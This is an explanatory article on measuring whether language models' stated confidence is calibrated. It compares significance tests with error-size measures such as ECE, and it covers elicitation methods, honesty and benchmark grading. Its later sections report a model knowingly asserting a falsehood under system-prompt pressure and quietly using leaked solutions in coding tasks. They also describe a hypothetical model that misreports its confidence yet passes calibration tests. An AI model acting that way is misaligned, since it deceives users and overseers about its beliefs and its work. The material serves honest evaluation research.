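# Judging whether a model's confidence is calibrated by statistical tests and by error size

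## What calibration is and the two ways to judge it

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the forecast events happen. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten, 2022) gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 60% chance of rain on many days. If it rains on 60% of those days, she is calibrated at 60%, and if the same holds for every probability she states, she is calibrated overall. The same definition applies to an AI model that attaches a probability to each of its answers. If the model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability should be right.

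People check calibration in two ways. Some run a statistical test of whether a set of graded answers is compatible with perfect calibration. Others estimate how far the stated probabilities are from the rates at which the answers turn out right. Both groups call a good result "calibrated", yet they can reach opposite verdicts on the same answers.

### Confidence, correctness and the calibration curve

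Take a question and a model's answer to it. The model's confidence, P, is the probability it attaches to that answer being correct, a number between 0 and 1. A grader marks the answer, and Y records the mark: 1 for correct, 0 for wrong. The model is calibrated if

E[Y | P] = P

for every value of P that it uses. E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among the cases with this value of". An average of ones and zeros is simply a fraction, so the formula says that among answers with confidence 0.8, the fraction correct is 0.8.

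That average is taken over the whole question population, meaning all the questions about which the evaluator wants a verdict, weighted by how often each occurs. The evaluator has only a few hundred or a few thousand graded answers, and the fraction correct among them will be somewhat above or below the fraction in the population. A single answer provides almost no evidence about calibration. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes the UK Met Office's explanation that a dry garden after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong, and that only a long run of days with that forecast can show whether 80% was the right figure.

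A stricter notion exists for classifiers that spread their probability over several options. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) describes two classifiers given the same image. Both put 0.9 on "no creature", but one puts the remaining 0.1 on "person" and the other on "animal". An evaluator who checks only the top answer cannot tell them apart, though the difference might matter for a self-driving car. Someone reading a chatbot's reply usually sees one answer and at most one confidence figure, so the formula above, which the literature calls confidence calibration, is enough there.

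The calibration curve gives the true rate of correct answers at each confidence level p, c(p) = E[Y | P = p]. With confidence on the horizontal axis and the rate of correct answers on the vertical, a calibrated model's curve is the diagonal. The model is overconfident where the curve is below the diagonal, because it is right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident where the curve is above it.

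Because the true curve can't be known, evaluators plot an estimate of it, usually by grouping answers with similar confidence and computing the fraction correct in each group. This plot is called a reliability diagram. Silva Filho and colleagues draw one from a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so that group's point is above the diagonal. It rained after 7 (23%) of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, which is close to perfect calibration.

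The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, where accuracy is the overall fraction of correct answers. Its sign gives the direction of the error, positive for a model that is overconfident on the whole and negative for one that is underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports from a preregistered study that language models are "like people, too sure they are right", meaning that confidence exceeded accuracy on average, which is a positive signed gap.

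A signed gap of zero is necessary for calibration but not sufficient, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 answers at 70% and gets 90 right. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 80%, but each confidence level is off by 20 points. Milder versions occur in practice. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, tested a model of the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 1.01, very close to the ideal of 1. The calibration curve followed the diagonal for risks up to about 15%, but the model overestimated risks above 20%, where a doctor would most want accurate predictions.

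### How calibration differs from accuracy and from ranking

A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove more generally that a model is calibrated if its forecast for each case is the true rate among all cases that share some feature, whatever that feature is. Calibrated models therefore range from a useless one that gives every case the same forecast, because its feature is the same for every case, to the best possible one, whose feature identifies each case completely.

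A model can be calibrated at 80% even if none of its questions has an 80% chance of a right answer. For example, half of its 80% answers might concern geography, where it is right 95% of the time, and half chemistry, where it is right 65% of the time. The average is 80%, so the model meets the definition. In *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk models, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) list agreement between predicted and observed risk for every possible combination of patient characteristics as a separate, stronger grade of calibration, which they call utopic.

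An accurate model is not necessarily well calibrated either. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared LeNet, an old five-layer image classifier, with a 110-layer ResNet on the same set of images. The ResNet classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. They propose that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the training loss by raising the network's confidence, and so keeps raising it beyond what is warranted.

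Language models show a similar split. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence, and the most accurate model did not score best for calibration. Several did worse than a calibrated random guesser despite reasonable accuracy. The researchers used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, which does not measure calibration alone. A perfectly calibrated model that always says 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, against about 0.05 for a perfectly calibrated model that always says 95%. Because the score favours accurate models, the most accurate model's failure to score best is stronger evidence of the split.

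A third property is ranking, which is good if a model's right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that puts 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one has a perfect AUC, even though every answer it gives 95% is wrong. Halving all of a model's confidence figures would greatly change its calibration without affecting its ranking.

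Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison, on 2 million patients, of two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206. A doctor who chose the model with the higher AUC would therefore have treated almost twice as many men.

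### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test of calibration starts from the null hypothesis of calibration, the assumption that the model is perfectly calibrated, and the evaluator tries to reject it. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) states in symbols that, under this hypothesis, each answer is correct with probability equal to its confidence score. If all the answers have confidence 90%, the null hypothesis is that every one of them has a 90% chance of being right. The simplest calculation also assumes that the answers are independent of one another, which is not always true of test questions.

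The evaluator can calculate how often each kind of sample would occur if the null hypothesis were true. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis, of data at least as far from it as the data she observed. For example, suppose we treat the 15 forecasts in the forties in Hallenbeck's table as forecasts of 45%. If the true chance of rain were 45%, eight or more of the 15 days would be rainy about 35% of the time. So the point above the diagonal in the diagram is no evidence against the forecaster.

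A p-value is calculated by assuming that the model is calibrated, so it cannot be the probability that the model is calibrated, though it is easy to misread that way.

To turn the p-value into a decision, the evaluator chooses a significance level in advance, most often 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. At the 5% level, the test wrongly rejects a perfectly calibrated model in at most one sample in twenty. It can also make the opposite mistake and fail to reject a miscalibrated model. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects calibration when the model is miscalibrated by a given amount, and it depends heavily on the number of answers.

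When a test does not reject the hypothesis that the model is calibrated, the evaluator learns only that the sample is compatible with calibration. It may be just as compatible with considerable miscalibration.

### Three samples at 90% confidence

Suppose a model gives every answer with 90% confidence, and an evaluator worries that it is overconfident. So she uses a one-sided test, which counts only accuracy below 90% as evidence against the model.

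In a first trial she grades ten answers and finds seven correct. The model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. If the model were calibrated, the chance of seven or fewer correct answers out of ten would be about 0.07. This is above 0.05, so a 5% test does not reject the hypothesis that the model is calibrated.

For larger samples there is a shortcut. With k correct answers out of n at confidence p, compute

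z = (k/n − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

This is the shortfall divided by the typical size of chance fluctuations in the fraction correct. Under the null hypothesis, z rarely falls below −1.64, so a one-sided 5% test rejects when it does. The shortcut is unreliable with ten answers, because seven correct gives a z of about −2.1 and would reject, while the exact calculation does not. If the evaluator grades 10,000 answers and 8,800 are correct, the gap is 2 points and chance fluctuations are about 0.3 points, so z is about −6.7, far below the cutoff, and the test rejects. With 88 correct out of 100, the gap is still 2 points, but chance fluctuations are 3 points, so z is about −0.7 and the test does not reject.

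| Correct answers | Gap | One-sided p-value | 5% test | True rates the sample leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 20 points | about 0.07 | does not reject | about 35% to 93% |
| 88 of 100 | 2 points | about 0.25 | does not reject | about 80% to 94% |
| 8,800 of 10,000 | 2 points | below one in a billion | rejects | about 87% to 89% |

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, ranges built by a method that captures the true rate in at least about 95% of samples.

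Judged by error size, the ten-answer sample is the alarming one. If the model really is right only 70% of the time when it says 90%, it makes three times as many errors as its confidence implies, and a p-value of 0.07 is not a good reason to dismiss that. The test would probably miss an error of this size anyway. With ten answers, it rejects calibration only when six or fewer are correct, which happens in about 35% of samples if the model's true rate is 70%.

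But a defender of testing can reasonably reply that nobody has yet shown the 20-point gap to be real, because the interval for the true rate runs from 35% to 93%, which includes 90%. An evaluator who published "miscalibrated by 20 points" from ten answers would be reporting mostly chance variation.

With 10,000 answers, the strengths of the two views are reversed. The testing view is correct that the model is not perfectly calibrated, since chance can't plausibly explain the result. The size view is correct that the discrepancy is small, and the interval now estimates it precisely. Neither the p-value nor the gap can determine whether the discrepancy is harmless, because that depends on how the model is used. The model made 1,200 errors where its confidence implied 1,000, and for some purposes a fifth more errors is serious.

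The p-value depends on sample size. The gap is the same for 88 of 100 as for 8,800 of 10,000, but the test begins to reject calibration somewhere a little above 600 answers. Guo and colleagues remark that perfect calibration is impossible in practice. If they are right, the null hypothesis is false for every real model, and a sufficiently sensitive test will reject any of them once the sample is large enough. For someone who takes the size view, this is the main objection to testing, because the evaluator already knows that the model is not perfectly calibrated and the result mainly shows whether she collected enough data.

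Vaicenavicius and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern. They note that one model can pass the test despite having a larger estimated error than a model that fails it. They criticize the common practice of comparing raw estimates, because each estimate has its own bias and spread, and they prefer p-values. Their criticism is sound, but p-values can mislead just as badly when used to choose between models. An evaluator who relied on them here would prefer the model with seven right out of ten to the one with 8,800 right out of 10,000, only because she had checked fewer of its answers.

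### From rain forecasts to neural networks

Both views are older than machine learning. According to the history in *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022), meteorologists were already suggesting in the early 1900s that forecasters state probabilities and compare them with what happened. Hallenbeck's table is an example of the size view, since it lists forecasts beside frequencies and includes no test. Formal tests came later, with Cox formulating one in 1958 for a collection of yes-or-no predictions and Miller proposing another in 1962 for several series of such predictions.

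Statisticians still quote the definition in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), which calls a forecaster well calibrated if, of the events to which he assigns 30%, the long-run proportion that occurs is 30%. Dawid also named the plot of proportion against forecast the "empirical calibration curve". The long run in this definition is conceptually infinite, so there is no sampling error and the two ways of judging calibration agree. They differ only when someone has to judge from a finite record. Dawid touches on this case too, imagining a forecaster who gives a value for each of a very large number of quantities, with even odds that the quantity will exceed it, and then finds that 80% did. He suggests borrowing "the logic of significance testing" to reject the basis of the forecasts.

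Dawid's main theorem is that a forecaster who updates day by day and obeys the laws of probability must be certain that he will turn out calibrated in the long run, however bad his record so far. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of rational belief. It is also a reason to have someone other than the forecaster judge his calibration.

In 1980, Hosmer and Lemeshow introduced a test that groups patients by predicted risk and compares the expected and observed numbers of events in each group. It became a routine check on medical risk models, but medical statisticians have since turned against it. Van Calster and colleagues advise researchers not to use it because the grouping is artificial, the statistical power is low, and the p-value doesn't show the type or extent of miscalibration. Riley and colleagues want every validation study to include a smoothed calibration curve, and add that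 a miscalibrated model may still be clinically useful.

Some clinical papers now report both verdicts. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification* concerns kidney injury in patients with sepsis. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected calibration on the validation patients (p = 0.002), but the researchers found the agreement on the calibration curve acceptable and judged the model adequately calibrated. They explain that the test is highly sensitive to sample size and can reject over minor deviations even in cohorts of moderate size. This argument is sound for very large samples but weaker for moderate ones, where a test usually rejects only if the deviation is sizeable. With 100 answers at 90% confidence, for instance, it rejects only if 84 or fewer are correct. Their appeal to the curve would be more persuasive if they had given a number for the largest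 error they were prepared to accept.

Machine learning researchers came to favor judging calibration by error size early on. Guo and colleagues used expected calibration error (ECE) as their main measure. ECE is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, and they credit it to Naeini and colleagues (2015). They used it to argue that modern networks had lost the good calibration researchers found in smaller networks in 2005. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, describe ECE as the most widely used measure of calibration since then.

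Statisticians objected almost at once, with an argument from the testing view. An estimated ECE is hardly ever zero. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) notes that even when the true error is zero, how far the estimate is from zero depends on the number of cases. Lee and colleagues conclude that a researcher who claims improved calibration because of a smaller ECE may be reporting noise, and should first have to show statistical significance.

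Some later work combines the two views. *TCE* (2023) runs a binomial test, the same calculation as in the seven-out-of-ten example, on each of a model's predictions and reports the percentage that deviate significantly from the observed rates. Sun and colleagues build a confidence interval for a squared-error version of ECE. If the interval includes zero, the test data do not distinguish the model from a calibrated one. The interval's upper end is the largest miscalibration still consistent with the data.

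## Deciding which confidence to judge and what it can show about honesty

The calibration formula requires a confidence P for every answer, but a language model produces text, so an evaluator has to decide how to get a number from it. She can ask the model for one, take one from its internal probabilities, or infer one from its behavior. These numbers often differ, and a model can look well calibrated on one and badly on another.

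### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot and gives the figure a user would see. But the model generates that figure as text, and it need not track the model's chance of being right. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models how likely they were to solve each question in seven benchmarks. The figures from gpt-oss-20b beat random numbers on all seven. Those from Qwen3-8B did worse than random numbers on three, the hardest benchmarks in factual knowledge, mathematics and general exams.

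An evaluator can also measure confidence from token probabilities. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to the token "B" is a natural measure of its confidence in option B. The evaluator needs an interface that returns these probabilities, and commercial ones often don't, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. Token probabilities are also hard to interpret outside multiple choice. A model that is certain that Paris is the capital of France may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so a low probability for one wording doesn't show that the model doubts the answer.

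Training can also change how well calibrated token probabilities are. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which it learned to predict a large body of text, but less so after the reinforcement learning that followed. So a good result for a pretrained model does not show that the chatbot built from it is well calibrated.

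To avoid the problem of wording, the evaluator can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability of "Yes". Yang and colleagues credit this method, P(True), to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). It also requires token probabilities, and some models are heavily biased toward one reply. Yang and colleagues used a version that omits the answer and asks only whether the model can solve the question. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the probabilities this version produced for gpt-oss-20b had a mean squared error of 0.60, compared with 0.19 for the model's stated confidence. The error fell to 0.02 when the researchers used graded questions to convert each probability into an observed success rate. This improvement means less if a model fails nearly every question, because assigning a low probability to every question would then do almost as well.

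The last of the common methods is agreement. The evaluator asks the same question many times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and takes the share in the largest group as the confidence. If seven of ten answers agree, the confidence is 70%. The evaluator needs no special access, but must collect many answers per question and have a person or another model group them. Wang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question and had GPT-5.4 group them.

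Agreement isn't correctness, and a model can give the same wrong answer 50 times out of 50. The share in the largest group is also biased upward. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers. In ten tries the more common one will turn up 6.2 times on average, so the evaluator will record 62% where the true figure is 50%. Wang and colleagues remove this bias by choosing the answer from one half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. This gave an ECE no larger than the simple method's for all 15 pairs of model and benchmark they tried. (Fifty answers to one question are not 50 independent questions, which matters for sample size.)

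An evaluator who has the model's weights can also train a probe, a small statistical model that predicts success from the activity inside the network. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, probes predicted success better than random numbers did for every model on every benchmark, and used less computation than generating one token. However, training a probe requires graded questions, and its output is an outside estimate rather than a confidence the model expresses to a user.

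The choice among these figures can reverse a comparison. Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models on more than 4,100 SimpleQA questions each and measured agreement with the split-sample method.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
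| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Claude is clearly the best calibrated of the five models when judged by stated confidence, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini are far ahead of it when judged by agreement among repeated answers. Claude's average agreement was about 84%, but it was right only 48% of the time. With thousands of questions, these gaps are much too large to be chance. The researchers counted a reply with no readable percentage as 100% confident, which may exaggerate the errors in stated confidence.

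Wang and colleagues value agreement because it doesn't depend on a model's report about itself, which is a good reason to use it as a check. But if users will see the stated percentage and act on it, an evaluator should judge that percentage, because good calibration of some other figure doesn't help those users.

### One answer or the success rate on a question

A model may give different answers when asked the same question twice, because it picks its words partly at random. A confidence figure could therefore describe either the chance that a particular answer is right or the fraction of the time that the model gets the question right. Yang and colleagues call matching the first "response calibration" and matching the second "capability calibration". Plainer names are answer-level and question-level calibration.

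Suppose a model has a 50% success rate on each of 100 questions. It answers each question once, rereads what it wrote, and then states its confidence. It gives 90% to 50 of the answers, of which 45 are right, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 are right. These figures are calibrated as probabilities that the particular answers are right, but as estimates of the model's success rate on each question, they are all off by 40 percentage points.

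A chatbot can also be underconfident in the answer it shows. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A chatbot built on this model asks it each question 25 times and shows the user the majority answer with a confidence of 60%. That matches how often a single answer is right, but the majority answer is right about 85% of the time, so the chatbot is underconfident in it by about 25 points.

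In these examples the confidence depended on the particular answer, or the answer was not a random draw. If the confidence depends only on the question and the evaluator grades one randomly drawn answer, the two calibration curves are identical, because the marks average out to the success rates. Yang and colleagues go further and require the confidence to equal the success rate on every question. They would therefore reject a model that gives 80% confidence on both geography and chemistry when it is much better at geography. They check this by estimating each success rate from 100 answers. For a question the model gets right half the time, that estimate is typically off by about 5 percentage points.

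They also show how the Brier scores at the two levels are related. If m is the model's success rate on a question, and its confidence depends only on the question, then

question-level score = expected answer-level score − average of m(1 − m)

The subtracted term measures the randomness in the model's own answers. A model that assigns 50% confidence to each question it solves in half its attempts has an answer-level score of 0.25, which looks poor, and a question-level score of 0, which is perfect.

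Someone deciding whether to trust a reply needs the answer-level figure, while someone deciding how many attempts to run needs the question-level one. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability m, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − m)^k. With a success rate of 20%, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one correct answer, yet a single wrong answer would make the model seem unable to answer the question. Yang and colleagues predicted the results of 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B on a set of competition mathematics problems. Predictions based on perfect knowledge of whether one sampled answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.154, while those from a probe trained to predict success rates had an error of 0.013, even though the probe was far from perfect.

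### Honest reports and calibrated reports

At either level, calibration compares a report with outcomes, while honesty compares it with what the model believes. If B is the probability that the model itself gives to its answer being right, the model is honest about its confidence when the confidence it reports, P, equals B. Since the definition of calibration does not include B, an honest or dishonest model can be either calibrated or miscalibrated.

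| Case | Model believes | Model says | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and calibrated | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Honest, not calibrated | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Calibrated, not honest | 95% on half its answers, 65% on the rest | 80% on all | 95% and 65%, so 80% overall |
| Neither | 60% | 95% | 60% |

The honest but miscalibrated model states the confidence it has, but that confidence is too high, like that of someone who learned history from a bad textbook. The model that is neither honest nor calibrated states high confidence when its internal confidence is low, perhaps because users prefer a firm answer. An evaluator who looks only at stated confidence and outcomes will see overconfidence in both and can't tell which model is dishonest.

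The calibrated but dishonest model is harder to detect because it would pass a calibration test on a million questions while misreporting its confidence on every answer. Training that rewarded it for stating a figure close to its average accuracy could produce this behavior, even without a motive we would recognize as deceptive.

Calibration is still some evidence about the information a model has. If its stated confidence varies widely and matches its accuracy at each level, then whatever produces that confidence has information about which answers are right. The model reports at least part of that information, but it may not report all of it.

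Some developers use the word honesty more broadly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one component of honesty, alongside truthfulness and non-deception, and describes it as expressing appropriate uncertainty. (A system card is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model.) This broader use is sensible for describing a trustworthy assistant but risky for interpreting a test result, because readers could mistake a low calibration error for proof that the model reports its beliefs.

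To judge honesty in the narrower sense, an evaluator needs separate evidence of B, and there is no agreed way to get it. None of the figures above directly measures belief. Claude Opus 4.6 stated less confidence than the agreement among its answers would suggest, and its stated figures were closer to the truth. Agreement probably measures something other than belief, such as how firmly the model has settled on one answer. If it did measure belief, we would have to call the more accurate stated figures dishonest.

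### A constant 80%

A model that always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is uninformative, like that of a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day. If a user has five answers from the model and one is probably wrong, the confidence figures don't help her find it because they are all the same.

A model that says 80% on all 1,000 questions and gets 800 right is calibrated. So is a model that says 95% on 500 of them, getting 475 right, and 65% on the other 500, getting 325 right. The two are equally accurate, but a user who will act only on answers with at least a 90% chance of being right can use 500 answers from the second model and none from the first. ECE is zero for both models, while the Brier score is about 0.16 for the first and 0.14 for the second, where lower is better.

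In a benchmark posted to an online forum in 2026, a data scientist gave each of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic 54 questions that required estimating the sizes of bird genera, families and orders. ECE ranked GPT-4o as the best calibrated because its confidence and accuracy both hardly varied and happened to match. A flat confidence that matches a flat accuracy is calibrated by definition, so this was not a misranking, as the data scientist called it. However, the ranking doesn't show that GPT-4o's confidence was the best at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

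The match may also have been luck. With 54 questions, chance typically moves a model's measured accuracy by 5 to 7 points, and the author estimated that it would take about 1,000 questions to tell two of the Claude models apart. A model that uses more distinct confidence values is also not necessarily better calibrated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more of them than Claude Sonnet 5 and was worse calibrated.

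A developer who wanted a good ECE could therefore measure a model's accuracy on similar questions and have it state that number as its confidence every time. This is one of several ways misreporting can improve a score, depending on the measure.

### Why common grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks ignore confidence altogether, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason why models state falsehoods with confidence, a failure known as hallucination. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if the model knew it, and got three different wrong dates. (Checking for agreement would have exposed these as guesses.)

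Their argument starts with pretraining. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen someone's birthday can't work it out. They prove a lower bound on the rate of false statements by a pretrained model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / false statements) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities fail to separate valid statements from false ones. The ratio is based on counts of possible statements, and it is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. δ measures miscalibration. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, we should therefore expect the pretrained model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts.

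In the bound, δ takes all the texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and compares their share of the model's output with their share of the training text. Users care about a different kind of calibration, and the bound does not imply that a model with that kind has to hallucinate. A chatbot can say "I don't know", or give a date and add that it is probably wrong, without violating the bound. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

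*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses their account alongside a theorem by Xu and colleagues (2024) that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as hallucination, which would presumably include "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't teach models to admit ignorance because grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is 20% sure of an answer has an expected score of 0.2 if it guesses and 0 if it admits doubt. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One declines the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets 8 right and scores 68, but also makes 32 false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined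 give no credit for "I don't know", including the software benchmark SWE-bench and the expert-level exam Humanity's Last Exam.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, with 0 points for "I don't know". A model whose chance of being right is p should then answer only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering, and should decline. They want this rule in the mainstream benchmarks, since a few specialized hallucination tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

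The proof about incentives is correct and, as they say themselves, almost trivial. It is less certain how much hallucination it explains. They offer no experiment in which a new grading rule reduced hallucination. Right-or-wrong grading also penalizes models for not answering, but not for hedging. If the grader looks only at the date, "30 September, but I'm only 20% sure" earns the same expected score as a flat "30 September". So the grading better explains why models guess than why they sound certain when guessing, which seems to require other causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same case against right-or-wrong grading but adds that training on human preferences can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct.

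### What developers measure

At least one developer now reports a score that penalizes wrong answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, includes results on AA-Omniscience, which tests how well a model answers factual questions on 41 topics from memory. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the target set at 50%, although Anthropic does not mention telling the model the penalty.

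Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5 but within the error bars. It declined less often and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. The card does not state the number of questions, but even with that number, readers could not tell from the score whether the model is calibrated. Out of 100 questions, a model that answered 57 correctly and declined the rest would score 0.57, and so would one that answered 78 correctly and 21 incorrectly and declined one. At best, a decision to answer shows that the model's confidence was above some threshold. The card's section on honesty and hallucinations contains no calibration curve and no ECE.

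For honesty in the narrower sense, Anthropic uses a benchmark called MASK. An evaluator first elicits the model's belief about a claim, then pressures the model through the user's messages or the system prompt (the instructions an operator gives it), and checks whether it contradicts that belief. Anthropic reports results on 904 prompts with 95% confidence intervals, which at that sample size extend at most about 3 percentage points either way. Mythos 5.1 was honest less often than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Its written reasoning shows it recognizing that a claim is false, for example that the moon landing was faked, and then asserting it because the system prompt asked for it and the harm seemed low. No calibration test would have found this, because the model's beliefs were correct. The method depends on the model accurately reporting its belief when first asked.

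Anthropic also gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose files contained the solution. The model used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. This rate was higher than that of three other Claude models, but Anthropic notes that the differences are not statistically significant because the sample was small.

OpenAI's recent evaluations also mostly test whether a model is truthful about its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucination on cases that users had flagged, and has separate tests for deception in coding and for behavior when a search tool is broken. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called Blocker Deception, which checks whether a model admits to obstacles that stopped its work. User-flagged cases are useful for tracking known failures, but they over-represent questions a model has already gotten wrong, so an error rate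 on them can't be compared with the model's confidence on ordinary questions.

Developers also use "calibrated" in a looser sense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's description of its next model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The phrase comes from an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model on biology and chemistry problems, and it means that the model overrated the originality of small variations on existing work. This warning is useful to scientists, but it is a judgment about the model's taste in research ideas and isn't based on stated probabilities that anyone could check against outcomes.

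## Choosing the questions

The choice of questions can determine whether an evaluator finds a model calibrated. Calibration compares the model's confidence with its rate of correct answers on a population of questions, so the same model can be calibrated on one population and badly miscalibrated on another.

Take the model described earlier that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right on 95% of geography questions and 65% of chemistry questions. It is calibrated if half its questions come from each subject. For a chemistry teacher who asks nine chemistry questions for every geography question, it is right only 68% of the time, so it is overconfident by 12 points. In general, suppose that a share w of the answers with confidence p concern a certain type of question, and that the model's success rate on that type is m. Then the calibration curve at p is

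c(p) = sum of w × m over all types of question

The success rates depend on the model, but the shares depend largely on who picks the questions.

### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues show how much this matters in practice. They asked 11 models to state their confidence on six sets of questions. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by nine percentage points overall. The table shows the results for each set, averaged over the 11 models, with gaps calculated before rounding.

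| Question set | Task | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | judging whether a supplied answer is true | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ | true-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | guessing a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ | multiple-choice science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 |
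| SAT-EN | reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 |

(On HaluEval the models did not answer anything themselves. The 52% is the share of supplied answers that were true.)

The overall gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the mix of questions. If every question in these results counts equally, confidence averages 81% and accuracy 72%. Both are lower than the headline figures, but the gap is still nine points. If every question set counts equally, the gap is seven points. If the paper had used only SciQ and SAT-EN, its headline finding would have been that the same 11 models were underconfident, by about nine points, rather than overconfident.

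A set that is hard for one model may be easy for another. On the logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B was right 34% of the time with 89% confidence, while GPT-o3 was right 97% of the time with 82% confidence. The average of +25 for that set therefore includes one model overconfident by 55 points and another underconfident by 15.

All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the sizes of these gaps are a poor guide to current models. A model's overall gap will still depend on the mixture of questions as long as its gap differs from one kind of question to another.

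### LifeEval and visible difficulty

The six sets differ in subject and format as well as in difficulty, so comparing them can't show that difficulty causes the change in sign. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. They tell the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and ask it to guess the person's age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The question is very hard with a radius of 1 year and fairly easy with a radius of 20.

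They then calculate the true probability from US actuarial tables. For a guess g and a radius r, it is

p = sum of S(i) × q(i) over the ages i from g − r to g + r

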